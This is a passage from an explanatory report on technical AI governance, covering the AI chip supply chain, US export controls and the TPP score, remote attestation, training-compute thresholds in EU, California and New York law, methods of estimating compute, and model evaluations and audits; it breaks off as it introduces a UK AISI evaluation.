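# Technical AI governance and the semiconductor supply chain

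## How AI chips are made and what technical governance means

Technical AI governance is the use of measurement, testing and engineering to make rules about artificial intelligence workable. Governments can require developers to check their most capable models for dangerous abilities, or forbid the sale of certain computer chips to certain countries. Applying such rules requires ways to test a model, measure the computing power used to train it, and find out where a chip is a year after it left the factory. A large part of this work concerns hardware, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. A small number of companies, mostly in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, make those chips and the machines that produce them.

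*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines the field as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". In the paper, governance covers how people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI. Technical work can reveal a problem that calls for a rule. For example, someone who follows progress in video generation might foresee a wave of deepfakes. It can also help officials choose between instruments, such as registration and disclosure, whose success may depend on technical details. Finally, it can supply the means of enforcement, which still have clear gaps. Policymakers took up the idea of watermarking AI-generated content (hiding a signal in it that a detector can pick up) while it was still unclear whether the available methods were good enough. The field differs from AI safety research, which tries to make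 the systems themselves behave better.

Reuel, Bucknall and their colleagues sort the open problems by what they concern (data, compute, models or deployment) and by six capacities that a regulator, auditor or developer might want.

| Capacity | What it allows | One example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment | Evaluating an AI system and its wider effects | Tests of a model that give reliable results |
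| Access | Examining systems and data at a tolerable cost to privacy | A way for outsiders to study a company's model |
| Verification | Checking a claim that a developer makes | Confirming where a chip is |
| Security | Protecting models, data and chips from theft or tampering | Hardware that resists being opened and altered |
| Operationalization | Turning laws and principles into procedures and standards | Rewriting a policy goal as a requirement that engineers can meet |
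| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI development changes | Mapping the supply chain |

The capacities overlap. Reuel and colleagues do not endorse the tools, many of which they call "hypothetical and speculative", and some could be used for harm as well as good. A mechanism that lets a regulator detect a secret training run could also let a government see what a private citizen computes.

### From lithography machine to cloud customer

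The H100 is a convenient example of how AI chips are made. Nvidia introduced it in 2022 and has since released two more powerful generations, Blackwell and then Vera Rubin, which are made in much the same way. Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies manufacture them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites figures from 2021 to 2023 that put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors, which include the H100, above 90%. Google and some other large buyers design their own AI processors, but these also have to be made in advanced factories.

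The route to an AI chip begins with ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines. These machines project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and shorter wavelengths of light allow finer patterns. ASML's older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced work use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while its extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. No other company makes EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

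ASML sells its lithography machines to foundries, which manufacture chips for other companies. TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan, makes the H100. It builds the chip layer by layer over several months. For each layer, it deposits a film of material, exposes the pattern and etches away the unwanted material. TSMC also needs many machines from other suppliers, chiefly Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The chip's designers depend on software from American firms such as Synopsys and Cadence.

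TSMC's lead is growing. Its share of foundry revenue rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to figures from the market tracker TrendForce in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). It reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% that quarter and China's SMIC had 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures include simple chips for cars and household goods, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. For finer manufacturing processes (10 nanometres and below), Sastry and Heim's group put TSMC's share at about 90% in 2020, with Samsung making up the rest.

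A processor this fast sits idle unless data reach it quickly, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips right beside it. Three companies earn nearly all HBM revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (figures are rounded), according to Counterpoint Research data reported on a Korean news site in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). A year earlier SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so shares can shift quickly among the three. The Chinese firm CXMT is not one of them, but it had 9% of the market for all DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, in the third quarter of 2026. Counterpoint expected that share to shrink as the Korean companies began to deliver the newest HBM, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

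In the next step, packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a slice of silicon full of fine wiring, a technique it sells as CoWoS. Specialists such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States also do some of this work. Server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro then typically put eight of the finished packages in a machine.

The servers end up in data centres, which can be very large. Sastry and Heim's group give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced in 2023. Nvidia's own eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 2,500 needed for a cluster that size would draw about 25.5 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. Most users of AI chips rent them by the hour from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or from one of the smaller "neoclouds" that specialise in AI.

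### Why compute attracts regulators

Compute (the computing power used to train or run AI models) is an ingredient of AI, along with data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern, because it is detectable, excludable (people can be denied access to it), quantifiable and concentrated in supply. They also argue for acting while a model is in development. Once a model exists, people can copy it easily, run single copies on modest hardware, or steal it, so a regulator who watched only how people use models would miss a lot.

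A large training cluster can be detected because it needs megawatts of power, industrial cooling, building permits and a site as big as several football fields. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. But some operators could hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial plant, and training spread thinly over many sites would be harder to spot. Regulators may also find a data centre without knowing what it is used for. Most data centres do ordinary computing alongside AI, and to tell the two apart a regulator needs reports from the owner, which intrude on privacy.

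Excludability means that someone can keep others from using a chip. The holder can cut its power or network connection, and while one user occupies it, nobody else can use the same computing power. Access to an algorithm is harder to restrict; the US government tried with the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. But the power to exclude belongs to the chip's holder, so once a government lets a chip go abroad, its control depends on the new owner's obedience or on some mechanism in the hardware. Withholding chips also doesn't undo a finished training run, because the resulting model is already saved as a file.

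Compute is also easy to measure. An official can count chips and look up their speed, and a developer can add up the floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run, although methods for counting the operations were not fully standard when the paper came out. The bigger difficulty is that regulators care about what a model can do, which is harder to measure, and compute is only a rough guide to it. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, and the paper concedes that a narrow model trained with little compute may still be dangerous.

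On concentration, the paper acknowledges that supply chains change and that chipmakers might manage without EUV machines, though less efficiently. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026), SMIC now makes AI processors for Huawei with DUV machines instead, and industry insiders estimate that about 40% of the chips are usable, compared with the usual 80%. Export controls also give the target country a reason to build its own suppliers. Still, two years of market data suggest that chipmaking has become more concentrated outside China. TSMC's share has risen by eight percentage points since 2024, while SMIC's has stayed a little above 5%.

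All four properties hold for computing on an industrial scale and weaken quickly below it, and the paper itself recommends leaving small-scale computing alone.

### Denying compute and attaching conditions to it

A government can use this leverage to keep chips, or the machines that make them, away from a country or company. It can also allow access to compute on condition that the buyer, for example, reports large training runs, submits models to safety tests, or runs only software that an inspector has approved. Sastry and Heim's paper includes policy ideas of both kinds, such as redistributing AI development across countries and requiring several parties to agree before a risky training run can start.

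People often confuse denying chips to a country with making access to compute depend on safe conduct, partly because the same tool can serve either goal. To deny chips, officials need to know who the buyer is and where the chips are. To make access depend on safe conduct, they need to know what the buyer does with the compute for as long as the buyer has it, and be able to take it back, which is much harder. Most US chip rules since 2022 have aimed to deny chips to China, and a system that does this well may do nothing to make models trained in the United States safer.

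What a control of either sort can achieve depends on the answers to five questions:

1. How few suppliers are there, and how soon could a buyer replace them? Nobody else sells EUV machines. Plenty of firms assemble servers.
2. How visible is evasion? An EUV machine is about as big as a bus and needs regular service from ASML's engineers, whereas an eight-chip server fits in a van.
3. What can the control tell apart: destination, owner, use, safety conduct? A foundry knows its customer and the design, but has no view of any training run. A cloud provider knows who is renting and roughly how much.
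4. How fast does it act? A provider can close an account in minutes. A ban on machines takes effect over years, as the other side's equipment ages and the technology moves on.
5. Who decides? For an ASML machine the Dutch government has a say, for a chip US officials may, and for a cloud account it is often just the company.

There are very few firms to monitor near the start of the semiconductor supply chain, but they know almost nothing about how anyone will use the chips. Far more information is available near the end of the chain, but it is spread across many more firms.

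### Export licences and the TPP score

Denial works mostly through export licences. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues them. An exporter first finds the product's entry on the department's control list, which is 3A090 for advanced AI chips. That entry, the destination, the buyer and the intended use determine whether the sale needs a licence. Most goods can go to most destinations without one. When a licence is required, the exporter submits an application naming the product, quantity, buyer, final user and purpose. BIS consults the departments of Defense, State and Energy, and a 1995 executive order gives all four agencies 90 days to resolve the application or refer it to the president. Officials follow a stated policy for each kind of case, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a decision on the merits.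 They can also attach conditions to a licence.

The procedure relies on documents. Export officials assess the buyer named on the form, but they may never learn if that buyer resells the chips six months later. They call such resale diversion.

US export controls also have to reach chips made abroad, such as the H100, which is made in Taiwan. US export law covers goods that leave the United States, American goods wherever they are, and foreign goods with enough American content. The foreign direct product rule adds certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is a product of them. Because TSMC's factories use many American tools, the rule lets BIS require a licence for a chip that a Chinese company designed and a Taiwanese company made, even if the chip never enters the United States. The rule has several versions, each limited to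 particular products, destinations or named buyers, so it does not cover every chip. It works only as long as foundries need American tools, which makes it another form of control through concentrated supply.

To decide which chips need a licence BIS uses a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

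The factor of 2 is there because a multiply-accumulate step counts as two operations, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Chip data sheets normally list the doubled figure already, so the score is the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 gives a score of roughly 15,800. (Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros, but the score uses the ordinary "dense" figure.) With 8-bit numbers the chip runs about twice as fast, so the score hardly changes. The formula includes bit length so that a manufacturer cannot lower the score by quoting the speed at another precision.

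BIS introduced TPP in October 2023 and set the main licensing threshold at 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area and covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine. Neither measure includes memory. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, scored only about 2,400 but had faster memory than the H100, which matters a great deal for running a model rather than training one. The US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025.

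### Remote attestation and trusted execution environments

A licence has little to offer anyone who wants to know what a chip is doing after delivery. Remote attestation offers something. It is a signed statement by which a chip proves to a distant party its identity and the software it runs, and it works like this:

1. During manufacture the chipmaker places a secret key in the chip's circuits, where ordinary software cannot read it. The chipmaker also signs a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures made with the secret one.
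2. When the chip starts up, a small built-in program computes a fingerprint of the software before running it. If anyone has altered a single character, the fingerprint comes out different. Engineers call this fingerprint a measurement.
3. The verifier, who might be a customer or a regulator, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs that number and the measurement with its secret key.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate, makes sure that the random number is the right one (otherwise the answer could be an old recording), and compares the measurement with a list of approved software.

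A measurement made at start-up is of limited use if the machine's owner can tamper with the program afterwards. A trusted execution environment protects against this by running the program in a sealed-off part of the processor. The hardware blocks or encrypts access to that part's memory, so even the machine's operator cannot read or change what runs inside. The H100 has such a mode, which a company can use to run a valuable model in someone else's data centre. The company can ask for an attestation before sending the model over.

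Together, the two features are of limited use for governance. The verifier learns which software is running, but not whether it is training a model above some legal limit, unless the approved software itself keeps count. The signature does not contain the chip's location either. Anyone who extracts the secret key from the chip can also forge the statements. Chipmakers designed these features largely to protect customers from hackers and prying data-centre staff. A state that owns the chips and has a laboratory and plenty of time is much harder to defend against.

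### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress may soon extend several of these controls through three chip bills included in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the yearly law that sets US military policy. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, the MATCH Act would restrict more chipmaking tools, and the Chip Security Act would require a means of tracking chips sent abroad. The first two would simply deny access to chips or tools. The Chip Security Act would set a condition on where chips go, which supports denial but would not make access to compute depend on safe conduct.

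The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July 2026. Eight days earlier, a motion to open debate had failed in the Senate by 50 votes to 46, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Beijing had already protested against the effort to attach the chip measures, as Chow (2026) reported on 17 July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The House text had no comparable provisions, as Kasanmascheff (2026) noted in late November in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, so the decision to include the chip measures was up to the negotiators who merge the two chambers' versions.

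On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that described this as the first signal of his support. The next day the reporter Maggie Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, wrote that he was the last lawmaker whose consent the bills needed and that the bills had changed little. As of 4 December the negotiators had not published the final text, which both chambers still have to pass and the president has to sign.

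The three bills look likely to pass. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and these bills have now cleared the stage at which the White House usually presses for changes. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill. The three bills' final requirements are less certain, because the public has so far seen only earlier drafts and accounts from anonymous sources.

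## Training-compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York set theirs at 10^26. A developer who exceeds the threshold must check the model for dangers, publish or file certain documents, and report serious accidents. The developer may continue training, and the laws don't restrict who may buy chips.

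### The EU's duties above 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade press, gives 10^23 FLOP as the point where a model with broad abilities starts to count as one. The provider of such a model must document it and comply with copyright law. Much heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, officials presume that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

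According to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or reasonably foreseeing that it will. In the notification, it can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that its model is an exception despite its size. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission may reject the argument.

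If the presumption stands, the provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a malicious user might, and reduce the risks it finds. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply, and can now demand access to a model. Its whole evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

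### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The full text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results.

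Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The definition of an incident is narrow. For example, theft of a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that make up the model) counts only if it leads to death or injury. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer". It must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments in its model reports, and send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the dangers from its internal use of its models.

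New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a heavily amended final version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The biggest change from California's law is that developers must report incidents faster, within 72 hours. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), that period can start before a developer is certain that an incident occurred, as soon as it knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that one did.

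New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and pay a share of the supervising office's costs. This duty is the closest of any in the three laws to a licence, though the statement mainly covers addresses, owners and contact persons. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The law does not cover companies that only host, license or build on other firms' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

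| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Further test for the heaviest duties | None | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Recipient | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services |
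| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Both states also require developers to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both reserve their main civil penalties for large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must still report incidents, but it doesn't face those penalties if it fails to.

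### Where the figure of 10^26 came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) summarises the order's main requirement as reporting to the federal government any AI system trained with more than that amount. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly. The rule would also have covered owners of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and BIS never finalised the rule.

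By then California's SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, had used the same figure. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, plus versions of them fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 more operations, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing in part that a law about the largest models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 still kept the 10^26 threshold. The California State Assembly's *SB 53*, an official analysis, lists amendments that loosened the bill by raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropping independent audits, and excluding models below the compute threshold.

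### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, which is 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, another 4. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

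6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers perform about 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so the run above would take them about 9.1 million seconds, or 105 days.

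These figures are close to those of a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from July 2024. Meta published its size (405 billion parameters) and training data (15.6 trillion tokens), which give 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports the same estimate from the Austrian regulator RTR. Meta also said that training took 30.8 million H100-hours. At 40% utilisation, the hardware method gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% more. Interrupted runs or slightly lower average utilisation may explain the gap. Both estimates are well above the EU's threshold and well below the American ones, but a model nearer a threshold would be harder to classify. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept either method, with an error of up to 30%.

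The first formula can greatly overestimate training compute for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, if all the parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With its 14.8 trillion training tokens, the correct figure is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The formula also works poorly for reinforcement learning, in which a model may write thousands of attempts at a problem and learn from only some of them. It misses most of the computation used to generate those attempts, which a calculation based on chip-hours would include.

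### How many models are above the thresholds

Neither the EU nor the two states seem to have published a count of models above their thresholds, and the unofficial counts disagree. Most rely on data from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of published models. The compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions reported that Epoch's April 2026 data had 12 notable models above 10^25 FLOP. A month later, the same site's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gave a secondhand figure of more than 30. Growth can't explain the increase, because Epoch had already counted more than 30 such models by June 2025. The figure of 12 is probably wrong or covers a narrower group, and the figure of 30 is probably out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months.

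The number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations is even less certain, because leading developers now rarely publish compute figures. The first was probably Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. The flagship models of the other big American developers may well have passed the threshold since then.

Both counts should rise fast. O'Gara and colleagues cite Epoch's finding that compute in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the past decade. At exactly fourfold a year, compute grows tenfold in about 20 months, so the largest training runs would reach the American thresholds only about 20 months after the European one. In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. They also expected the number of models added each year to rise.

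### Compute as a first filter

Compute has a big advantage over any measure of danger because a developer knows it early. A company has to book tens of thousands of chips months ahead, but nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it has been trained and tested. The EU can therefore ask for notice when a provider foresees crossing the threshold, and California and New York can cover a developer that merely intends to cross it. The threshold is also easy to apply, since it exempts nearly every university, start-up and ordinary business without anyone having to examine their models.

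The argument that large training runs are hard to hide works for the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California and New York, at least for now, but rather poorly for the EU's threshold of 10^25. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Their servers alone would draw some 37 megawatts, which is hard to conceal from a power company. But 1,000 H100s could reach 10^25 in under ten months on about 1.3 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre can supply. Renting the chips at two or three dollars an hour each would cost between $14 million and $21 million.

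### Efficiency, distillation and run-time compute

The main weakness of a compute threshold is that it can miss a model more capable than one it covers. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and used less than an eleventh of the training compute, but outscored it on most of the tests in the DeepSeek-V3 developer's report. The EU's rule presumes systemic risk in Llama 3.1 405B but not in DeepSeek-V3. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, with wide uncertainty. If that continues, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take a tenth of that in a little over two years.

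The usual reply is that the largest developers also benefit from better algorithms and apply them to more compute than anyone else has, so dangerous new abilities should still tend to appear first in models above the threshold. I can think of no clear exception among general-purpose models so far.

The threshold does much less to address models that reach the same ability with less compute a year or two later. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary.

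Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a stronger model's answers, speeds up this catching-up. In January 2025 DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples, mostly from its R1 model, and the resulting 32-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several maths and coding tests. The smaller model's compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger model. New York's original RAISE Act also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, but the final text has no such clause.

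California and New York count the compute used for reinforcement learning, which a developer can keep adding for months after a model's release. The developer therefore doesn't always know the total in advance. A model might start at 8 × 10^25 operations and cross the states' threshold of 10^26 with its third update.

None of the thresholds counts the compute a model uses when it runs, which matters more now that models reason at length before they answer. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on a set of visual puzzles. The same trained model solved 76% of them in its efficient setting and 88% with about 172 times as much compute. A law based only on training compute treats both settings as equally risky, although users who can pay for more compute can get more out of the model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly make up for this by requiring large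 developers to assess the risks of using their own models internally, where run-time spending may be highest.

### Revenue tests, capability triggers and revisions

New York adopted the revenue test in place of a compute-based definition of large developers, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The test spares small firms the paperwork and keeps a big company under the heavier duties as long as it has at least one model above 10^26. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. A company like that could train a powerful model and owe only the basic duties. And because the revenue test applies on top of the compute test, it doesn't cover efficient models below the compute threshold.

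Under Article 51(1), the European Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk, whatever its training compute, if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the compute threshold. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This is the best way to address DeepSeek-V3 and distillation, but someone has to notice the model and test it. The compute threshold was supposed to avoid that slow work, and 36 people can't examine every new release.

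The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have supported a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a revision, and it seems not to have made one by early December. The choice is awkward because training runs are growing, so the threshold will soon cover hundreds of models unless the Commission raises it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

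A threshold could instead move with the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning estimated that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But developers would need to know how much compute their rivals had used to tell whether the law applied to them, and rivals keep that secret. California would probably find this hard to accept, because the criteria listed in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* include that developers should be able to tell early whether they are covered and that outsiders should be able to check. The department must review the definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change the definitions.

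### Who checks the figure

Outsiders mostly can't check how much compute a developer used for training. SB 53 requires developers to publish details about a new model, including the languages it supports, but not its training compute. New York's disclosure statement doesn't cover compute either, although the office that runs the scheme may ask for more information. In the EU, providers must record training compute in technical documents that the Commission can request, but the figure still comes from the provider. National Law Review advises companies to write a "coverage memorandum" with their computing assumptions, which would normally stay in the company's files. A developer who concludes that it used 9 × 10^25 operations doesn't register.

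Cloud bills would be a good check on such a claim, because they set an upper limit on the computing done on rented chips. Even at full utilisation, an H100 needs about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 operations on 16-bit numbers, or half that on 8-bit numbers. A developer that has no other chips and was billed for less than 14 million H100-hours can't have crossed the American threshold. A larger total proves much less, because the hours may have gone into several models, failed experiments or answering customers' questions, and a provider who sees only the rental can't easily tell which. Developers can also split a run's successive stages among several clouds, or own their chips and so have no cloud bill.

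Records from the hardware could fill some of these gaps. O'Gara and colleagues suggest verifying which chips are connected to each other at high speed, since large training runs depend on such links. An auditor who knew that a company had never linked more than 2,000 chips together could calculate the most computation a single training run could have used in a given time. Chips might also report their own workload. O'Gara and colleagues treat both ideas as research problems and call for much better protection against tampering before anyone relies on either.

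For now, an employee is more likely to reveal a false compute figure. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing "covered employees" who report a violation to the attorney general or federal authorities. The term includes only people responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who schedules training runs and knows how many chips ran for how long may not be protected.

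## Model evaluations as evidence for regulators

Even when a developer reports its compute honestly, a regulator learns only which models deserve attention. Learning more requires an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Companies have published evaluation results for years, mostly on terms they set themselves. A result becomes legal evidence when a law specifies who may demand the test, how much access the tester gets, and how an authority may act on the outcome. The EU has such a law for models, while Illinois has chosen to audit the companies.

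### The European Commission's power to test models

Under the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk tests it first. Article 55 requires the provider to use standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art and to document its findings. The Commission can now also run its own evaluations under Article 92. It may test any general-purpose model to check the provider's compliance if the documents it has requested are insufficient. It may also test a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel.

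The Commission can hire independent experts to evaluate models, and it will probably have to because its evaluation unit is so small. It can demand access to a model through an API (the interface other software uses to send the model questions and receive answers) or by deeper technical means, including access to the source code. A provider that refuses access risks the same fine as one that breaks its main duties.

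If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission order the provider to reduce the risk. The Commission can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It may talk to the provider first and make any commitments the provider offers binding. Providers can challenge fines and orders in the EU's courts, so an evaluation has to withstand criticism from the provider's experts. The Commission seems not to have published any Article 92 evaluation by early December, and nobody yet knows how strong a test result judges will require.

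### Annual audits in Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. It uses the same compute and revenue tests as California and New York, but also requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither of the other two states requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

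Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must have a safety framework like the one California requires, and an auditor examines the company's conduct and reports whether it has "substantially complied" with the framework. Suppose a company's framework commits it to testing every new model for help with biological weapons and holding back any model that scores above a certain level. The auditor checks that the company ran the test and kept its commitment. The Act doesn't require the auditor to repeat the test, and the developer chooses the level. A company with a lax framework could therefore get a clean audit by following it.

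The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents, but the Act doesn't expressly mention access to a model. The developer may forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer still picks and pays its auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts, and can pick a different one the following year.

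Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The attorney general can sue a large developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An audit that found problems would be useful evidence in such a case, but the Act does not let the state stop a release because of audit findings. The fines are also small compared with the cost of computing power. Renting enough H100s to cross the Act's compute threshold would cost at least $28 million at two dollars an hour.

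The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no penalties. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Ignoring the auditor breaks no law, though the Federal Trade Commission might act if a signatory had misled its customers. The accord probably can't replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules only if that document requires an independent audit at least as strict.

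### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests many leading models before release. It does so by agreement with the developers and has no power to block a release. Its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good example of the evidence a regulator might receive.

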